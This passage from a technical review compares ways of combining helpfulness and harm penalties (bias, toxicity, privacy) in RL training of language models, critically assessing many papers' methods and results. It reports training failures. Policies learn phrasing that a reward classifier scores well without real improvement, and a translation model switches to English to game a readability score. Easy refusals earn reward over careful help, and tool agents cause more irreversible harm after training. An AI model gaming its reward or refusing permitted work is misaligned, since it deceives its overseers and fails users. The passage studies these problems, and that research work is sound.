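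After training, fairness had risen from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency had slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Deng and Ji name no fairness evaluator other than the classifier that supplied the reward. If that classifier also produced the 0.93, the experiment shows that GRPO can raise its score with little loss of fluency, but not that the replies became less prejudiced, since the policy may have learned phrasing that the classifier scores as neutral. The 99.7% figure does little to rule this out, because it probably comes from the same kind of largely machine-written examples that the classifier was trained on, and the policy's replies can move away from those examples during training. Human readers or an outside bias test could have settled this. Deng and Ji also compare the trained model only with the original one, so they have no evidence that the schedule works better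 than fixed weights.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used a simpler sum. They trained one small network to score each reply for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and added the four scores with a weight of 1 each. They then used GRPO to train three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on about 6,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and the other scores rose by between 0.03 and 0.10. These figures also come from the network that supplied the reward. But in this study, three people also compared the trained and original models' replies to 100 prompts, a small test that doesn't depend on that network. They preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

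The same researchers also tried a reward model that predicts only the combined score. The smallest policy trained on it became slightly safer than with four scores (0.72 against 0.70), but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02, whereas with four scores it had risen by 0.04. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the separate scores kept the objectives in balance, but it is hard to see how, since the policy receives only their sum. The single score was supposed to predict the same average, so if both reward models were accurate, they would agree on the reward for any given reply and penalize a meaningless one equally. The difference must come from prediction errors or from chance variation between training runs.

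### Sums that punish the worst score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the aim that a reply should be good on every measure at once. For each property they choose a reference reply that is good enough, and they count a new reply as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the usual training rule for reward models, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two replies' scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. If the judgments on different properties are independent of one another, the probability that the reply is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

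reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

The logarithm suits training with a KL penalty. In theory, the best policy under such training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the multiplier is the probability that the reply is good on every measure.

The paper's example compares two replies on two properties. The first reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property. The second has a 99% chance on one property but only 45% on the other. If the reward adds the raw scores, both replies get exactly the same reward, because the second reply's very high score makes up for its poor one. With the transformed scores, the policy favours the balanced reply by 0.81 to about 0.45, a ratio of 1.8.

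The effect grows with the number of measures. Suppose one reply has a 99% chance of being good on each of helpfulness, bias and toxicity but only a 30% chance on privacy, while another has a 90% chance on each of the four. Adding the raw scores favours the first reply by a factor of about 63, because its three excellent scores outweigh the bad one. Adding the transformed scores favours the second by a factor of about 2.3. This is the strongest argument against adding raw reward-model scores when a designer has several penalties to combine.

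Improvements to a score that is already high also count for much less after the transformation. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a reply's probability by 10 under raw scores, but by only 1.01 under transformed ones. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such good replies, so using raw scores changes the policy a lot on weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues balance the properties through the reference replies, since this formula has no explicit weights. A lower reference for toxicity would be easier to meet, so the toxicity term would flatten out sooner and training would concentrate on the other properties. Their reference for helpfulness was an estimated score, such as the level that 75% of the starting model's replies to the same prompt fall below. They could use a stock reply, such as "I can't answer that", only for harmlessness.

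Independence is a strong assumption for bias and toxicity. It concerns the judgments about one fixed reply, so it could hold even if toxic replies were more biased than others. But a reader who is strict about insults may well be strict about stereotypes too. If the two judgments always agreed and each had a 90% chance of being favourable, the reply would have a 90% chance of being good on both counts, but the formula gives 81%. The formula would therefore partly double-count overlapping harms, as a weighted sum does.

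Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their transformed reward with a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both measures. The transformed reward won more often at every distance from the starting model. The test is fair for a designer who wants both properties at once, but it favors the transformed reward, which aims at almost exactly that outcome. A designer willing to give up a little harmlessness for a lot more helpfulness would need another test.

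Many of the harm scores in a three-penalty reward come from classifiers rather than from comparisons between replies, so they need no reference. If a classifier gives a probability p that a reply is toxic, the toxicity term in the reward is log(1 − p). This subtracts 0.05 when p is 0.05, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.95. A plain weighted sum with a weight of 1 would subtract 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The logarithm works well only if the probability is accurate, because a confident false alarm subtracts about three times as much as it would in the weighted sum. Perspective's scores would be a poor choice here, since Jigsaw set their scale on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

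Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a similar curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction grows with consumption: the first slice of bread matters enormously, and each further slice adds less. Their transformation has a threshold τ, below which a score is unacceptable:

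- above τ, the new score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1
- at or below τ, the new score is β · (r − τ)

A larger γ flattens the curve above the threshold, and a larger β makes it steeper below. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The chosen settings were τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2, with only the harmlessness score transformed. A reply with 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while one with 1 for each earns 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. A plain sum would give both replies 2. Below the threshold the curve is a straight line, so each further drop in the score is penalized equally. Under the Inada conditions, the penalty for each further drop would grow as the score approached its worst, and this is the feature that would matter most for safety. Squaring a penalty has that effect, at least partly.

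In tests on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, a larger language model compared the new version with one trained on the plain sum. It judged the new version more harmless in about a third of the comparisons and less harmless in about a tenth. The rest were ties, so the new version won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner. Helpfulness was nearly even, with the new version at 52%.

Further trials make it less clear that the shape of the curve explains the new formula's advantage over a plain sum. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the flattening above the threshold and kept the steeper slope below it, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. Their average, which the team had used to choose its settings, was 62.5%, compared with 63.5% for the full version. When they removed the steeper slope instead, the model became evasive and won only 7% of the decided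 comparisons on helpfulness. This is odd because the change reduces the pressure to be harmless, and it suggests the results are sensitive to the settings. The plain sum also had fixed, equal weights, while the new formula's settings came from a search, so a plain sum with a carefully chosen weight might have done better.

### Products and switches

Companies rarely publish the rewards behind their commercial chatbots. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, is an exception. It describes the reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5, its leading model at the time:

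reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between the two for a minor or borderline one. A reply with a severe violation therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is, whereas a weighted sum might still reward it.

If the scores are multiplied and helpfulness means only doing what the user asked, a flat refusal earns 0, the same as a dangerous answer, and the policy has no reason to prefer refusing. OpenAI's helpfulness score is therefore also high for indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model can't assist or offering a safe alternative that serves the user's purpose. The policy can then raise its reward by refusing well when a direct answer would break the rules.

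The method of combining scores changes how the customer-service replies from earlier rank. One method treats 1 minus each harm as a safety score and multiplies all the scores together. The reply with part of somebody's address then gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.34, the careful reply without it gets 0.51, and a flat refusal gets 0. This ranks the refusal below the leak, whereas a weighted sum with a privacy weight of 2 ranked it above. A refusal that scored 0.4 for pointing the customer to a legitimate way of getting the information would again rank above the leak. Alternatively, the designer could give any disclosure of an address a safety score of 0.

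If the scores are probabilities, their product ranks replies in the same order as the log-sigmoid sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The gaps between rewards differ, though. The log-sigmoid sum keeps falling as a reply gets worse, but the product stops at 0. If every reply in a GRPO group is a severe violation, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. The product also makes the penalty for a violation depend on helpfulness. Lowering the safety score from 1 to 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.45 if the reply's helpfulness is 0.9, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.1.

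The reward uses one safety score rather than a separate factor for each subject in OpenAI's policy, such as privacy or hate speech. Every training prompt belongs to one safety category, and the score measures compliance with that category's rules. A reply to a privacy question that protected the person's address but contained a stereotype might therefore lose no reward for the stereotype.

Yuan and colleagues compared this training with the older method of rewarding correct refusals, testing two otherwise similar models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new model was safer on ambiguous requests, whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Human reviewers, who looked only at prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90%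 of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the older method. They found its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is better evidence than most in the field, because it includes a controlled comparison and human judges who never saw OpenAI's policy. But it compares two whole approaches to safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. The new approach also taught the model to give partial answers during an earlier imitation-learning stage, and its graded safety score penalised minor violations less than severe ones. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have worked as well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't try one.

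A switch uses one score or another depending on the case. In its simplest form,

reward = safety, if safety is below a threshold; helpfulness, otherwise

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety gets a reward of 0.4, and making it more helpful doesn't raise the reward. Once its safety score reaches 0.5, the same reply gets 0.9. Further gains in safety then don't increase the reward, and a small scoring error near the threshold can more than double the reward or halve it. A related design rewards an easy goal only after the reply has met a harder one.

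An earlier chatbot, Meta's Llama 2 Chat from 2023, also had two reward models and balanced them during PPO training, as Li, Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Separate models help because each can learn from clear judgments about a single question. When one model learns from both kinds of comparison, an annotator who preferred a refusal for its safety and another who preferred an answer for its detail push its score in opposite directions.

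### Weights set by data

All these formulas leave some number for the designer to choose, whether a weight, a threshold or a reference reply. Fast RL, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the weights automatically during training. It aims for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

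maximise, over policies, the minimum over weights of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For any given set of scores, the least favourable choice puts all the weight on the lowest one, so the method amounts to raising the worst score. Jumping from one score to another at every step would make training erratic, so the software shifts the weights gradually:

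new wᵢ = old wᵢ · exp(−λrᵢ) / (the sum of the same expression over all scores)

The parameter λ controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose a policy scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for freedom from bias, 0.95 for freedom from toxicity and 0.5 for privacy, and each weight starts at 0.25. With λ at 1, one update raises the privacy weight to 0.33. If the scores stayed the same, that weight would reach 0.93 after ten updates, and the policy would be training almost entirely on privacy. In practice, the privacy score should rise as its weight grows, and the weight would then shift to whichever score had become the lowest.

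The method works only if the scores are comparable. A toxicity score of 0.95 may be alarming if most replies score 0.99, while 0.6 may be excellent for helpfulness, yet Fast RL would still move the weight to helpfulness because its score is lower. A score that no policy can raise much, perhaps because its classifier makes many errors, could also hold most of the weight indefinitely. Li, Zhang and colleagues allow the designer to smooth the scores and add a constant that favours some of them, but the weights then depend again on the designer's priorities. The learned multipliers in constrained training also change as training proceeds, but they respond to a limit set by the designer, which Fast RL does not have.

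Fast RL's gains on safety are slight. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, and compared Fast RL with fixed, equal weights. The harm model classified 44.9% of Fast RL's replies as safe, against 44.3% with fixed weights, so more than half were still unsafe by the measure used in training. GPT-4 preferred Fast RL's replies to the starting model's in 20.5% of comparisons and the starting model's in 18.5%, with the rest tied. With fixed weights, the figures were 17% and 19.5%. Fast RL did better on conversation and question answering, but the scores there measured text quality, not harm, and GPT-4 judged only 50 examples per task.

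Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, compute the weights once, before any policy training. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of replies against ten safety rules, with a separate rating from 0 to 1 for each rule. They then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is 0 if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy turned out to be worse at predicting which reply people had preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives each rule k a weight that falls with its entropy H:

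w_k = exp(−H_k / 2) / (the sum of the same expression over all rules)

The paper's extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), scores replies against a list of rules that includes respect for personal privacy, the absence of stereotypes about race, gender or sexual orientation, and the absence of derogatory language. Adding a weighted score for privacy is the same, apart from a constant, as subtracting a weighted penalty for the lack of it, so ENCORE in effect has separate penalties for privacy, bias and toxicity. This makes it closer to the three-penalty formula than *Safe RLHF*, which uses a single safety label. However, ENCORE has no separate score for helpfulness, and the researchers used it only to rank existing replies. They trained no policy on it, so how a policy would respond to the three penalties together is still unknown.

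On the safety tasks of RewardBench, ENCORE picked the better reply 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights that a neural network had learned. Most of the gain over equal weights came from the one task of the five that contains requests a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. A smaller part came from harmless requests that a model should answer, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.4%. A second test, on a different base model, is harder to trust. The extended version lists the same five task scores for that run as for another run on the main model, but the overall averages are 83.1% for one and 87.3% for the other, so at least one of the two rows is wrong.

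Low entropy also does not reliably show that a rule deserves a high weight. Suppose a rule gives only ratings of 0 and 1. Its entropy is about 0.10 if it finds a violation in 2% of replies and about 0.69 if it finds one in half of them. ENCORE would give the rule a weight about 35% higher in the first case because violations are rarer, regardless of how serious they are. A rule that rated every reply identically would get the highest weight even though it could never tell two replies apart, but the researchers think such ratings are unlikely in practice. They also offer a proof that ordinary training would give a high-entropy rule almost no weight. The proof treats evenly spread ratings as random guesses, but ratings can be evenly spread and still put the better reply first every time.

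The correlation holds for these ten rules and these datasets, but it concerns agreement with the people who labelled the pairs. A privacy rule could predict their choices poorly because they paid little attention to privacy. A designer who adds a privacy penalty to correct for that would not want ENCORE to lower the penalty's weight.

### Weights inside a learned reward model

A reward model trained on comparisons has no visible weights for privacy or toxicity, but it still favours some qualities over others, and regression can estimate by how much. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs. They had GPT-4 label each text for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, eloquent or in breach of someone's privacy, and then fitted

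reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁ · feature₁ + β₂ · feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its β (again unrelated to the KL penalty) estimates how many points it adds when the other features stay the same. The researchers call these estimates feature imprints. The estimate for harmlessness was 2.09, in a reward that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. By the usual conversion, a gap of 2.09 points means about an 89% chance that the higher-scoring text is preferred. Before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's pairs, the estimate was −0.85, so the earlier version apparently favoured harmful text. Over the same training, the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model also penalised breaches of privacy.

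These estimates could help a designer avoid counting a harm twice. If the helpfulness model already subtracts a point for a privacy breach, a separate privacy penalty adds to that deduction, so the effective weight on privacy is higher than the one in the formula. If the helpfulness model rewards eloquence, that reward may partly offset the penalty for a well-written stereotype.

The estimates depend on GPT-4's labels, though, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. A yes-or-no feature also counts a leaked first name the same as a leaked full medical record. The reward model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4's labels often agreed with the reward model there, so some of the human choices may have been mistakes or close calls. A weight learned from such pairs reflects both how consistently annotators noticed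 a harm and how much they minded it.

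## Why do the weights often fail to set the priorities?

The weights set how much each score counts in the reward for a single reply, but a policy learns from the differences between replies. If privacy has twice the weight of toxicity but its score is almost the same for every reply, it has little effect on training, even though the designer probably expected it to count for twice as much. A heavily weighted score may also have little effect if the policy can gain more by improving a score that is easier to raise, or if the harm is so rare that most updates contain no example of it.

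### Scores that vary too little or too much

Suppose the helpfulness scores of the replies to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.30. Nearly all the replies are polite, so their toxicity scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03. If the two scores are independent and both have a weight of 1, the variance of the combined reward is 0.30² + 0.03² = 0.0909. Helpfulness contributes 0.09 of that, or 99%, so ranking the replies by combined reward is almost the same as ranking them by helpfulness.

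Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the weight that GRPO in effect applies to each score:

effective weight = set weight × (standard deviation of the score ÷ standard deviation of the combined reward)

In the example, the effective weights are about 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for toxicity. The designer would have to raise the toxicity weight to 10 to make them equal. The combined reward would then vary more, so the effective weight of helpfulness would fall to 0.71 even though its set weight did not change. The balance also drifts during training. If the policy becomes more polite and the standard deviation of toxicity drops to 0.01, the effective weight of toxicity falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

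Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse the same problem through the correlation between each score and the advantage. When the scores are uncorrelated, this correlation equals the effective weight of a score whose set weight is 1. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same correlations, so it doesn't remove the imbalance. MO-GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by that score's standard deviation before adding the scores, so multiplying one score by 100 doesn't change the advantage. In a large group, each of K uncorrelated scores then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two scores and 0.5 for four.

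The first test of MO-GRPO was a simple simulation in which a program repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three noisy scores for each choice. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The simulation favours MO-GRPO, though, because the score with the widest spread was almost entirely noise. Helpfulness scores may instead vary widely because some replies are much more helpful than others.

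The translation tests by Ichihara and colleagues are more informative. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, scoring the output for accuracy and for how easy the Japanese was to read. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had begun to answer in English, which scored as readable because it contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini rated its translations above the original model's in only 35.6% of cases. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly and that share was 68.8%.

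Something similar happened with Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. But when the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's figure fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations almost as often as MO-GRPO's (71.5% against 74.0%). Fixing the flawed score therefore achieved most of the benefit of rescaling. In another trial, the researchers rescaled the scores with averages and standard deviations estimated before training, which also avoided the problem. A designer may only need to put the scores on sensible scales at the start, provided that the training prompts resemble those used for the estimates.

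The third test, on following general instructions, shows that giving two conflicting goals equal influence can leave both scores almost unchanged. One score came from a reward model that tends to favour long replies, and the other rewarded replies close to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, a Qwen model's reward-model score had gone from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome for two equally important goals in conflict. A designer who combined helpfulness with a safety penalty might see it as a stalemate. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, and give safety and style as an example.

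A reward with a small weight can also dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the extra reward, and dividing by the standard deviation made them as large as the differences in any other group. Whether the extra reward was weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks, because they had settled into predictable behaviour that accomplished nothing. Removing only the division restored success to the level reached without the extra reward. By the same logic, if all the replies to a difficult question are equally unhelpful, a difference of 0.01 in toxicity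 could determine the whole update.

### Different results with the same advantage

Even with scores on the same scale, adding them before normalising can hide how much better one reply is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two replies and two yes/no rewards, so each reply's total is 0, 1 or 2. Its method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does, and adds the results. It then normalises the sums across the training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out that last step.

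| Totals of the two replies | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The earlier table of advantages divided by n, which would give −1 and 1 here instead of −0.71 and 0.71.)

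When a prompt has two replies, GRPO reinforces the better one equally whether it scores higher on both rewards or on only one. GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly when it scores higher on both. If the rewards were for being helpful and for leaking no private information, then under GDPO a prompt whose replies differed in both respects, with the more helpful reply also being the one that leaked nothing, would influence the policy more than a prompt whose replies differed only in helpfulness.

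GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give another example in which three replies score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights its advantages would also be 0. Each reply scores 1 on exactly one reward, so its two normalised scores are equal and opposite and cancel. A helpful reply with a leak would likewise tie with a harmless refusal, and only unequal weights could separate them.

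In the experiments, GDPO usually did modestly better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its outputs had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that had worked for Wang's agents. The smaller model then never learned the format and scored 0% on it, so removing the division is not a reliable remedy.

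The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and replies of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Neither method improved accuracy, but GDPO nearly preserved it. The model exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of replies with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. In the programming experiment, which had three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong replies.

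A later comparison by another team was less favourable to *GDPO*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task and tested the models on a newer version of the same benchmark. GDPO was ahead with the smaller model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but behind with the larger one, 35.6% to 36.3%.

He and colleagues also identify a weakness that GDPO shares with MO-GRPO. Once the policy has mastered a reward, nearly all replies get the same score on it, and the small remaining differences are mostly noise. Normalising that reward separately makes the noise as large as the real differences in other rewards. In their example, fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41 and reverse the order of two replies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about GRPO. With other factors equal, halving the standard deviation of the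 reward quadruples the minimum error in the estimated update. He and colleagues propose a method called SAW, which weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so that a reward loses influence as its scores become uniform. Adding SAW to GDPO raised the larger model's accuracy to 36.6%.

None of these experiments measured bias, toxicity or privacy. Ichihara and colleagues studied translation and instruction following, and Liu and colleagues studied tools, mathematics and code, so any lesson for ethical penalties is an inference. The arithmetic applies to any scores, but the practical benefits may not carry over. A program can check a format or count tokens without error, whereas a toxicity classifier makes mistakes. If eight polite replies in a group have toxicity scores between 0.01 and 0.02, separate normalising turns these tiny differences into a full-sized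 training signal. The problem would be worst with a classifier that reacts to the names of demographic groups.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI agents as caregivers, comes closer to the three-penalty case. It describes a version of GDPO in which safety violations are one of five separately normalised rewards. Normalising gives a violation a large advantage even if the safety score hardly varies. But the paper lists as a limitation that safety is still only one of five rewards. Equal influence may be a great improvement for a penalty that had almost none, but it may still give that penalty far less priority than the designer intended.

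### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to keep their answers short within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. Liu and colleagues then tried to prioritize accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by keeping the weight on accuracy at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, the share of overlong replies on AIME was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% at these four weights, compared with 85.6% before training. The model was therefore almost as brief with a quarter of the original length weight as with the full weight.

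The policy may have been maximising the weighted reward. With the length weight at 0.25, the share of replies within the limit rose by about 81 percentage points, which added 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.20 to the reward. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points from its level before training, which lowered the reward by only 0.021. On these figures, the length weight would have to be below about 0.026 before the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain from shorter replies. This estimate is rough because AIME was used for testing, not training. The software also cut training replies off at 8,000 tokens, which presumably favoured short answers regardless of the length reward. Still, the calculation shows why a weight that looks small can be far too large when one goal is easy to reach.

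Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditioned reward, which rewards the easier goal only if the reply reaches a set threshold on the harder one. Here, a short reply received the length reward only if its answer was correct. The results on AIME were as follows.

| Length reward | Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO overlong replies | GDPO accuracy | GDPO overlong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
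| For any short reply | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For any short reply | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Only if correct | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

The model's accuracy was 55.4% before training. With the conditioned reward, GDPO raised it and still made most replies short. Changing the length weight also had a clearer effect. Under GRPO, each reduction in the weight produced more overlong replies. Under GDPO, nearly all the change came from the first reduction, from 1 to 0.75, and lower weights made little difference on AIME, so the weight still wasn't a precise control even with conditioning.

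*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, similarly recommends counting secondary rewards only once the answer is correct. The recommendation is based on four runs with variants of GDPO that normalised rewards separately, none of which did better than an existing method that normalised only the total. The evidence is limited, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

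This advice needs care when applied to ethical penalties, because avoiding harm is often the easy goal, and a refusal usually achieves it. Suppose that a reply earns one point for being helpful and another for leaking nothing. Under the easy-after-hard rule, only helpful replies can earn the privacy point, so a refusal earns 0, a helpful reply with a leak earns 1 and a helpful reply without one earns 2. This ranks the leak above the refusal. If the helpfulness point depends on privacy instead, the leaking reply earns 0, the refusal 1 and the careful reply 2. That order is right, but the refusal still earns an easy point, so the policy may learn to refuse before it learns to be careful. The designer has to choose the condition that matches the priority, even if the reward for the easy goal then has no condition.

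### Rare harms

If one reply in a thousand contains a serious leak, the chance that a group of eight replies contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every reply gets the same privacy penalty, so the penalty has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. These groups still push the policy towards more helpful replies, even if their style makes leaks slightly more likely.

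If the replies don't differ on any other score either, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about driving scenes, reports a training run in which the eight replies in every group were getting identical rewards by the end of 500 steps. The paper suggests giving safety-critical questions a higher weight, but under GRPO a higher weight can't create a difference between replies that all score the same.

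A very large weight also does little to increase the influence of the few groups that contain a leak. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if one of eight replies leaks and the privacy weight keeps growing, that reply's advantage approaches a limit of −2.65 and the other seven approach +0.38 each. Beyond a certain point, a higher weight only removes information about helpfulness, because the seven replies end up with almost the same advantage however helpful each one is.

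*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in agents that use software tools. The tasks came from ordinary, harmless requests, but about 12% of episodes contained a hidden hazard that made acting without checking first likely to cause irreversible damage. Checking always reduced the reward slightly. When the hazard was present, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of episodes before training and in 99.7% after GRPO. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 lowered this only to 98.6%, and multiplying them by 8 lowered it to 94.3%, still worse than before training. The other two models tested showed the same pattern.

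Their own method, TAP, normalises the rewards and then gives exponentially more influence to the worst attempts in each group. Compared with GRPO, it greatly reduced harm by Qwen3-8B with almost no loss in the share of safe tasks completed, but the agent still caused harm in 66.5% of the dangerous episodes. TAP also can't learn about a hazard from a group in which nothing went wrong.

A designer can make rare harms more common in training by choosing prompts that tend to cause them. If the chosen prompts led to leaks in 10% of replies, about 57% of groups of eight replies would contain at least one leak. Dong and colleagues did something similar on two of their benchmarks, raising the hazard's frequency from 10% to 40% of training episodes, although they then adjusted the weights to match the lower rate. But a policy trained mostly on requests for private data may learn to be careful only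 when a request looks suspicious.

A related problem is that good replies can be rare. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found in *F-GRPO* that groups of practical size can miss uncommon correct solutions, so training concentrates on the common ones. The careful reply in the earlier customer-service example could be similarly uncommon, and no privacy weight helps in a group that doesn't include it.

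### Balancing the updates instead of the scores

The methods so far change the scores or the advantages. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) instead changes the gradients. Each score's gradient gives the direction to adjust the model's parameters to raise that score fastest. GAPO builds on an older technique that averages the gradients with whatever weights make the average shortest. If any direction improves every objective at once, this average does too. But it depends mostly on the smallest gradient, which may belong to an objective that the policy already nearly meets. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before averaging.

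When there are two objectives, the first of these options gives both gradients a length of 1, so the shortest average lies halfway between them. GAPO then gives the two objectives equal weights after rescaling, much as MO-GRPO does with scores. The researchers calculate the gradients only for the model's last layer, because storing a full set for every objective would take too much memory.

Unlike the MO-GRPO and GDPO experiments, the GAPO experiments included a harm score. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. On the main test set, helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 7.48 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 7.92, and the share of harmless replies rose from 69% to 84%. Without gradient rescaling, helpfulness was almost as high, at 7.34, but harmlessness reached only 5.94. These scores came from the same reward models used in training. In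 a smaller test with GPT-4o as the judge, GAPO was nearly as helpful as models trained only for helpfulness and nearly as harmless as models trained only for harmlessness.

A second version, P-GAPO, lets the designer set priorities by weighting the rescaled gradients. It mostly did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the two weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers think that a weighted sum optimizes the main goal more directly when one goal dominates. Rescaling may therefore help least when a designer wants one penalty, such as privacy, to count far more than the others.

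## Can any choice of weights produce the wanted behaviour?

There may be no choice of weights that makes the wanted reply score highest, even if every score is exactly right, varies enough to influence training, and measures a harm common enough for the policy to learn from.

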